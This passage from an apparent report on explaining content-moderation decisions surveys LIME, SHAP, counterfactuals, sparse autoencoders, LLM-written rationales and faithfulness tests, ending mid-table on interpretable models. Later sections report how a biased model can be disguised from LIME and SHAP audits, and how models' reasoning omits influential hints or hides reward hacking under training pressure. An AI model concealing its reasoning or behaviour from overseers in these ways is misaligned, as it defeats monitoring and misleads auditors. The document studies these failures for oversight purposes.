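The shares add up to 0.80, the difference between this post's score of 0.90 and the lowest score, 0.10. SHAP has divided the extra 0.30 from the combination equally, adding 0.15 to each feature's separate effect. Someone who sees only the two shares cannot tell that the features reinforced each other.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley's shares meet three conditions. The shares and the starting value must add up to the model's score, and a missing feature must get a share of zero. If engineers change the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. With these weights, the formula in the example matches the scores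 of 0.10 and 0.90 exactly and spreads the error evenly over the other two scores.

This result is limited because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, it assumes that v, the score for a partial set of features, has already been defined, and the choice of definition matters. In the example, leaving out the slur means that the post does not contain one. Lundberg and Lee instead treat a missing feature as unknown and use the model's average score given the known features. Suppose the average is taken over a review queue in which half the posts contain the slur and, independently, half have reports. For the same model and post, the starting value is then 0.425 instead of 0.10, and the shares fall to about 0.31 and 0.16.

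Many SHAP calculations assume that features are independent, which is doubtful in moderation because posts with slurs are more likely to be reported. The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since a 30-word post has more than a billion possible subsets of words. Software therefore estimates each word's share from a sample of subsets.

LIME and SHAP are useful to developers, especially across many posts, where they can show, for example, whether a dialect word often gets a large share of the score. A moderator can use the numbers to decide what to check first. Numbers such as "slur 0.55, reports 0.25" are not much more helpful than a formula to someone whose post was removed.

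### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that matters

Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. Soon afterwards, they and Russell proposed a kind of explanation that companies could give without revealing how their models work (*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, 2017). It was meant to help the affected person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

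To compute such an explanation, one looks for the most similar input that gets a different outcome. For the removed post, x, this means finding the altered post x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.70

where d measures how far apart the two posts are and f is the removal score. Wachter and colleagues turned this kind of problem into a search that ordinary training software can run:

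minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the person would need, and the software keeps raising λ until the altered input's score is close enough to y′. The software changes only the input and leaves the model fixed, whereas training adjusts the model to fit fixed data.

In the example, taking away the slur lowers the score to 0.20 and taking away the reports lowers it to 0.50, so either change keeps the post up. SHAP gives the slur more than twice the share it gives the reports, but the counterfactual method treats them alike, since each was necessary for the removal. Both answers are correct, because SHAP divides up the score while a counterfactual concerns the decision, which depends on the threshold. If the platform lowered the threshold to 0.40, the Shapley values would not change, but taking away the reports would no longer keep the post up.

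The two counterfactuals give the author different ways to respond. The author can edit out the slur. They can't withdraw other people's reports, but if they learn that the reports were decisive, they could argue that those were part of a coordinated campaign. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended giving several counterfactuals instead of only the closest one.

The choice of distance measure strongly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This favours explanations that change only a few features. They tested several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. At first the search produced impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 where the data allowed only 0 or 1. After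 they restricted race to those values and used their suggested measure, the search found that one student would have received an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0 instead of 39.0. Another student would have needed a score of 33.5 instead of 28.0 and to be white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. However, an explanation that does not mention race does not show that race was irrelevant.

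Counterfactuals are harder to compute for photographs, because a search over pixels can find images that the classifier mislabels but that lie slightly outside the range of real pictures. Wachter and colleagues thought more research was needed before anyone relied on counterfactuals for such data. The method also ignores how features affect each other in the world. Without the slur, fewer people would probably have reported the post, so its real score might have been closer to 0.10 than to 0.20.

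### Highlighted words and comparable cases

A highlight is usually a feature attribution shown in colour. The software computes a number for each word or patch, for instance with LIME, and shades those with the largest numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for a classifier that sorted online discussion posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. The highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of which were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same two subjects that came from other sources.

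They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the highlighted patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and highlights could easily show this fault, so the result supports highlights as a tool for developers more than for moderators.

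Highlights suit moderators because they are quick to read and point to something in the post. But they cannot show factors outside the post. In the example, the software would shade the slur but could not show the user reports, although the post would have stayed up without those reports.

An example-based explanation shows other cases instead of parts of the case being explained. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists such "exemplars" among the alternatives to attribution. One common technique uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs. The software finds the past posts whose embeddings are closest to the new post's and displays them with human reviewers' decisions. If the three nearest posts all quoted a slur to condemn it, and reviewers restored them, the moderator has a reason to look at the new post again. The technique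 assumes that posts with similar embeddings are also similar in ways that matter under the rules. Such explanations are harder to offer to users, since the platform would be showing them other people's removed posts.

Examples can also give a view of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure that selects a few cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible without repetition. They asked people without machine-learning expertise to compare two classifiers using explanations for a handful of documents. Most picked the one that worked better on new data, and did so more often when the procedure had chosen the documents than when they were chosen at random.

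### Rationales written by language models

Language models can explain a moderation decision in ordinary sentences. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. A platform that changes its rules must retrain such a classifier, but with gpt-oss-safeguard it only has to edit the policy.

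OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. Gpt-oss-safeguard first works through the policy in a separate reasoning channel, then gives its answer in the format the platform specified. The answer can be a single digit, or a record containing the verdict, the numbers of the rules that apply, a confidence level and a short rationale. One sample rationale reads: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing."

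A rationale for removing the post might be that the author used the slur to attack someone rather than quoting it. This connects the post to the rule, which a share of 0.55 cannot do. But the model could use the user reports only if its input included them. If the scoring model removed the post and a language model wrote the reason afterwards, the rationale describes a second judgement of the post, not how the scoring model produced the score of 0.90.

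The gpt-oss-safeguard models handle only text, so they could not have examined the breast cancer photographs on Instagram. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a similar model from another developer that also accepts images and can write a short trace citing the violated categories before it gives a verdict. General-purpose models can also give reasons. In an example from *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged a post for nearly the same one-line reason, that it combined an antisemitic reference to the Holocaust with sexual language. But a model can apply a policy without giving a reason. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models against the policy of the social network Bluesky. One model gave a score in answer to each of ten separate questions, one per type of harm, and the testers took the highest score above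 0.5 as the verdict.

A fluent rationale can misstate the policy as well as the post. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy they were given. In a test that required correct labels under several policies at once, the larger model succeeded in 46.3 per cent of cases. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these models. It advises using small classifiers to select the posts that need reasoning, but a platform that does this will have no rationale for most of its posts.

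The model's explanations are mainly for the platform's own staff. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the benefit as transparency for the organisations that use the model, and OpenAI's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, describes the raw reasoning as not intended for general users. The short rationale could also serve users. If it gives a rule number and a sentence about the post, a moderator can check the verdict against the policy, and the post's author can contest it.

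### Looking inside the network

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches use only a model's inputs and outputs, and a written rationale is itself an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation between input and output. As a network processes a post, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Much of this work starts from the view that a single position in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little.

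A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate these meanings. It rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original from it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hⱼ

Here x is the list of activations, h is the longer list, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the W's and b's are numbers learned in training. ReLU turns negative values into zero. In the last line, the first term penalises lost information, the second penalises using many entries of h at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of h is called a feature, which here means a pattern inside the network rather than an input such as a word. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

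An autoencoder might show whether the network has separate features for attacking someone with a slur and for quoting one, a question the other methods leave open. SHAP, for example, might show only that a slur raised a post's score. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for recommendations, noting that attribution gives insight into individual predictions but typically does not reveal what the dimensions of an embedding mean.

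Most of the work on platform-style models concerns recommendation. Klenitskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied the method to a model that predicts a user's next item using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They found the resulting features easier to interpret than the network's original dimensions. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) used an autoencoder to find and reduce a recommender's bias towards popular items.

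Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, inserted autoencoders into recommenders for films and music. The recommenders had learned only from what people watched or played, but many of the features in the film recommenders matched tags that viewers had written, such as "Quentin Tarantino". Vague tags such as "boring" had no distinctive features. The researchers then boosted individual features. For a viewer of classic Hollywood films, boosting the feature for "Children" added *Toy Story* to the recommendations. Boosting a feature tests its label, because a feature that only seemed to mean "children" would not reliably produce children's films. With at most 32 features active per user, one recommender kept 95 per cent of its original accuracy on a standard measure. In another type of recommender, many tags shared the same features, and one way of choosing which feature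 to boost failed completely.

In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026), Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon tested the method on data where they knew the right answer. They had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 fictional shoppers, each a mixture of a few of 75 types such as "dog lover" or "new parent", and trained a recommender on these histories. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 types from the recommender's embeddings, but was worse at measuring how much of each type a shopper had. In real purchase data from about 5,000 American consumers, they used the named features to search for new parents and people who had recently moved. The highest-ranked users were on average 5.3 times as likely as others in the data to have reported the event.

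That search shows an auditor what a recommender has learned about people, but it also makes sensitive facts easier to extract. Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that engineers can find and remove a sensitive feature once it has a name. They also discuss studies from 2026 in which autoencoders with partly random components matched fully trained ones on language models, or failed to recover features known to be there. In their own test, the partly random version matched the fully trained one only when they compressed the embeddings heavily. A language model named the features, so the names also need checking.

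In content moderation, the closest work screens text that AI systems write, not users' posts. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) describes running a string of profane and derogatory terms through an autoencoder to find the features associated with toxic language, with the aim of making a language model's output less toxic. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses features from a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to flag unsafe text while a chatbot is still producing it. The same techniques could in principle show what a platform's hate speech classifier has learned, but they require access to the network's activations, so only the platform's engineers, and auditors or researchers it gives that access, can use them.

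## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

LIME will produce coefficients for any model, and a language model will write a rationale for any verdict, whether or not they reflect how the scoring model reached its result. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A program trained to imitate explanations written by people will learn to sound like them, but that training does not tie its sentences to the model's calculation. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning.

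People's ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because raters would already have to understand the model to tell whether the explanation was true of it. Agreement with human reasoning doesn't establish faithfulness either. Even if moderators and the explanation software both identify a slur as the reason for a removal, the model may have relied on something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being true of the model. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would never show what the model had used. Testers therefore have to compare an explanation with the model's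 behaviour.

### Deleting inputs, predicting outputs and scrambling weights

In a deletion test, the tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checks how far the score falls. Jacovi and Goldberg mention two measures, which one can write as

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top features alone)

If the explanation has identified what matters, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency close to zero. The removed post from the previous section scored 0.90 because it contained a slur and users had reported it. SHAP and LIME both ranked the slur first. Without the slur, the score is 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.70. With only the slur, the score is 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.40. The slur therefore mattered a great deal but does not account for the score by itself.

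Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. That assumption is false here, because deleting the slur lowers the score by 0.70 and deleting the reports lowers it by 0.40, a sum of 1.10, but the score can fall by only 0.80 in total. Deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond to the odd sentence as well as to the missing word.

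One can also test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do with other inputs. If the explanation is a small model, the tester can count how often it reaches the same decision as the original. LIME's formula for the removed post, −0.03 + 0.60 × slur + 0.30 × reports, matches the model's decision on all four possible posts when the removal threshold is 0.70. If the platform lowered the threshold to 0.55, the formula would wrongly predict the removal of a post with only a slur, because the formula scores that post at 0.57 and the model scores it at 0.50. For explanations in words or pictures, researchers can ask people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation alone. A rationale such as "this post is hateful" will do badly on this test because it doesn't indicate how the model would treat a slightly different post.

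In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier, depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, until none were left. A map that depends on what the network learned should change completely. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should have differed from those of a properly trained network.

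Plain gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Its map lost the information about which pixels counted for or against the label almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the bird in the picture was still visible, so an analyst judging by eye could have taken the map for a genuine one. On the breast cancer photographs, a map that traced the outline of the body would look sensible to a moderator, but it might look the same if the nudity classifier had learned nothing.

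The test results for particular methods are less certain than the lesson about judging by eye. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label. A platform would therefore have to run the test on its own model and its own kind of images. Even then, a pass shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

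### Different methods, different answers

An analyst who applies two methods to the same prediction will often get two different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists were bothered when methods disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, or whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another. They did not expect the numbers themselves to match, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities.

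Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the proportion of top features that two explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

A stricter version of this measure counts only features that also have the same position in both rankings. The researchers applied it to a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic, comparing the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Most pairs of methods scored below 0.1, meaning that they put fewer than one in ten of these words in the same position. The methods sometimes disagreed even about records of criminal defendants, which had only seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions for several defendants.

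LIME and SHAP agreed much better on photographs divided into patches, sharing about 95 per cent of their top patches. But when gradient methods ranked single pixels, the correlation between one pair of methods was 0.001. The news result is the closest to moderating written posts, although it came from an older type of network than today's language models.

The researchers showed a second group of practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

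Explanations that disagree may both be true, because the methods may answer different questions, as SHAP and the counterfactual method did for the removed post. But if a company can run six methods and publish the least embarrassing result, the published explanation is poor evidence about the model, even if the calculation is correct. A company could avoid this by committing to a method and its settings before seeing any results.

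*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more about it. This may make the explanations easier to use, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

Some of the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose posts with slurs nearly always attract reports, so the two features carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the slur, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the reports. A faithful ranking would put the slur first for one model and the reports first for the other. A stable ranking would be the same for both, and a complete one would not leave the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can have all three properties when inputs are correlated in this way, and a computer has checked the proof. A platform that retrains its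 model every week may therefore have to give a different main reason for the same decision, even though nothing has gone wrong.

### How to hide a biased model from LIME and SHAP

The disagreements so far arise by accident. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a company that wants to deceive. It uses a biased model but has to let customers or regulators query it, and they will examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods send the model altered copies of real cases, and these copies often look different from real cases. The company can train a detector to recognise them and build a combined model:

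e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case

e(x) = ψ(x) if x looks like an altered copy

Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Decisions about real people come from f, while the explanation method mostly records the behaviour of ψ.

The researchers made f as biased as possible by having it use only race to predict whether defendants would reoffend and whether communities had high rates of violent crime, and only gender to predict credit risk. The harmless model used a single feature unrelated to the bias. The researchers then counted how often the disguise moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation.

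| Data | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Decisions that stayed the same under the SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise built for LIME left all the biased decisions unchanged. In one example, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0.0 afterwards, when the irrelevant feature received the whole 0.42. The attack was less effective against SHAP. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the disguise succeeded in only 67 per cent of cases for the defendants and 71 per cent for the communities, because Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

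The attack needs a good detector, especially against LIME, and a disguise designed for LIME did not work against SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. The models in the experiment were cruder than anything a platform would use, and the results show that the attack is possible but not that any company has used it. But the experiment resembles an audit in which the auditor queries a moderation model from outside. LIME's copies of a post have words missing at random, so a platform could probably recognise them easily.

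Comparing real outcomes by race is a simpler way to catch this particular cheat, because the disguised model still decides real cases by race. Anyone with a sample of those decisions and the race of the people concerned could see the bias. An auditor looking for discrimination should start with such data and use explanations for further leads.

### What a Shapley value cannot reveal

Even with an honest company, some questions are beyond the reach of common attribution methods. Suppose a spam score depends only on the number of hashtags in a post. A user's post has five. An analyst computes its SHAP value by comparing it with two others, one with no hashtags and one with ten. Here are two models the platform might be using:

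| Hashtags | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In both cases the comparison posts average 0.40, so the hashtags' SHAP value is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. The user wants to know whether deleting a hashtag would lower the score. Assuming the scores change steadily between the values in the table, deleting one would lower the score under model A but raise it under model B. Because the SHAP value is the same for both models, the user cannot use it to decide whether to delete a hashtag.

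Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

- *Completeness*: the shares add up to the difference between the model's score for this input and its average score for the comparison inputs.
- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share is what it would be if that function were the whole model.

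The theorem also depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and some comparison inputs must lie outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple shape made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

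Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as a rising score and a falling one. Let specificity be the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof works like the hashtag example. Completeness ties the shares to the comparison inputs, which may be far from the user's post. One can therefore choose any behaviour near the post and change the model elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the post can then receive the same attribution.

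This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and computed explanations for 20 examples per dataset. They used the explanations to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked these judgments by changing the feature and running the model again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. LIME and two gradient methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they provide weaker evidence about explanations that use larger patches.

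### The case for narrower questions

Much of the defence of explanation methods comes from the same paper. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, where it exists, can always be used to tell correctly whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature. SHAP can fail at this because it also uses distant comparison inputs. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times.

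The counterfactual for the removed post can be checked with one query, which shows that the model would have left the post up without the slur. This check requires no theory of how to divide credit, but it does not show how the model would treat the same slur in another post.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that simplifies a model must lose information, so critics will always be able to find cases where the two differ. They compare a strictly faithful explanation to a unicorn and suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A highlighting method might be reliable enough for short English comments but not for sarcastic ones or for images with text on them. This seems a better standard for moderation than a general verdict on SHAP or LIME, though a platform would have to repeat the tests for each language and type of content.

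### When written reasoning leaves out the reason

Deletion tests are harder to apply to a written rationale because it does not rank inputs. Researchers instead plant an influence and check whether it appears in the rationale. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours one of the other options. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably changed its answer, and its written reasoning should mention the professor.

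A model's explanation of its answer often omits something that influenced the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can leave out hints that influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated this kind of test on models from several developers and measured the intermediate reasoning and the final answer separately. The hint appeared in 93.0 per cent of the reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, it appeared in 97.8 per cent of the traces and 5.3 per cent of the answers.

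This gap matters for moderation because OpenAI built the gpt-oss-safeguard models on the gpt-oss family, and a person whose post was removed would see at most the model's short rationale. In these tests, the hint was missing from that part of the output. The tests did not involve moderation, so the rate for safeguard models could be quite different. *Lie to Me* also found that models were less likely to disclose hints based on social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. Telling a model that many users have reported a post may work like social pressure.

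Measurements of faithfulness are uncertain. In *Lie to Me*, two ways of judging the models' reasoning produced overall faithfulness rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Conversely, a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint did not influence the answer. These are good reasons not to treat every omission as a false account. But a rationale that omits the deciding factor is of little use to someone who wants to contest a decision, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

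Training can make the problem worse. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), estimates the effect of training pressure on a model's written reasoning, using a small run that was not part of any production model. Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a good grade without properly doing the task. Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, but signs of it in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run for which Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google treats this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

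A platform could produce the same effect if it trained a moderation model to avoid rationales that reviewers dislike. The model might stop writing "many users reported this" but still rely on the reports. Grading only the final output may not prevent this. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that, in simple test environments, penalising a model for mentioning something in its final output also removed mentions of it from the reasoning. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. One run used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. The reasoning did not match the behaviour in that run, but it did in the run without the penalty. Two runs are too few to show that the penalty caused the difference, but they are a reason to investigate such penalties.

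### What an organisation could certify today

An organisation can certify the most about an explanation when the model is interpretable and makes the decisions itself. For example, anyone can repeat the sum in the logistic regression for spam. But calling something interpretable does not guarantee that the explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model. Many researchers had considered them a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

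For an opaque model, an organisation can certify the results of specific queries. It could state, for example, that a certain version of the model scored the post 0.90, that the same version scores it 0.20 without the slur, and that the threshold was 0.70. An auditor with access to that version could check all three numbers. The platform would have to keep old versions of the model and the exact inputs, including facts outside the post such as the number of reports.

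It can certify an attribution only in a weaker sense. It could publish the method and settings it chose in advance, how much the shares vary when it repeats the calculation, and how far scores fall when it deletes the top-ranked words compared with random ones. If it gave these figures for each language and type of content, readers could judge how much weight to give a highlighted word. The figures would not show that the model is free of bias, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated with their disguised models.

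A written rationale allows fewer guarantees. Staff can check that the rule it cites exists and that the words it quotes are in the post. They can also add a hint, such as a false note that an earlier classifier flagged the post, and report how often the verdict changes without the rationale mentioning the note. But they cannot certify that a rationale gives the real or complete reason for a verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests are indirect, rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

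This affects how a platform might meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". The platform could most easily produce a fluent paragraph from a language model, but that explanation would be the hardest to defend if a court appointed an expert to check it. A short statement based on recorded queries would give less information about the post, but the expert could test it.

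## What does explainability cost in accuracy, and what else can it cost?

Interpretable models have the explanations that are easiest to certify, so platforms would have little reason to use opaque models if interpretable ones were always as accurate. Many engineers believe, however, that more accurate models are harder to interpret. DARPA illustrated this belief with a chart in the announcement of its explainable AI programme. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

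The belief that interpretable models are less accurate is older than deep learning. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that simple and interpretable functions "do not make the most accurate predictors". Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was probably thinking of linear formulas and of decision trees from a 1984 algorithm that does not search for the best tree overall. Computers can now find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, so the gap in accuracy between simple and complex models is much smaller.

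### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin advises organisations to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, partly because post hoc explanations are flawed. She also argues that they usually lose nothing by following this advice, at least when their data are structured and have meaningful features, as in a table with columns for age and number of late payments.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm that searches for short rule lists produced this alternative from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

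- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. Clerks are also less likely to make mistakes when using the list. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

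Rudin adds that people can improve a model they understand. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. Performance differed by at most 1 per cent between algorithms on the same data. The team gained much more by seeing what the models relied on, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

An interpretable model also lets users see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. A moderator using an opaque classifier likewise can't see which factors it omits.

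Interpretable models do cost more to build. To find a short rule list, the software looks for the model f that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules in f

Here λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a simpler list. If λ is 0.01, the software will add a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such searches are hard in general because there are so many possible lists, but the one for the Florida data took less than a minute. Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts with the necessary training, but she thinks the extra work is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions.

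### Why a simple and accurate model often exists

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models f in a class F whose error is within a small margin of the best:

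Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

L is the average error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the margin. If the best model has an error of 10 per cent and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class with an error of up to 11 per cent.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, and Rudin's 2025 paper explain why this set is often large and why a large set probably contains a simple model:

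1. Many outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict perfectly.
2. Noise makes it easy for a flexible model to learn accidents of the training data, which lead to errors on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this and restrict themselves to less complex models. Within that smaller class, a larger share of models perform about equally well.
4. Simple models can approximate complex ones. A small decision tree, for example, can come close to many deeper trees. If the set of good models is large, some of the simple ones will fall inside it.

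Semenova and colleagues illustrate the last step with an example. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 complex models are good, and the simple models are a random 526 of the 100,000. The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent were good, it would take about 5,156 simple models to make the chance that low.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample in practice, so the argument depends on how well simple models approximate complex ones. An analyst also cannot directly measure how many models will do well on future data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that if an analyst trains several very different kinds of model and they all perform about equally well, a simple model may too.

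Rudin and colleagues show the effect on data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. FICO released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, because the organisers thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate on that data.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting loan default |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
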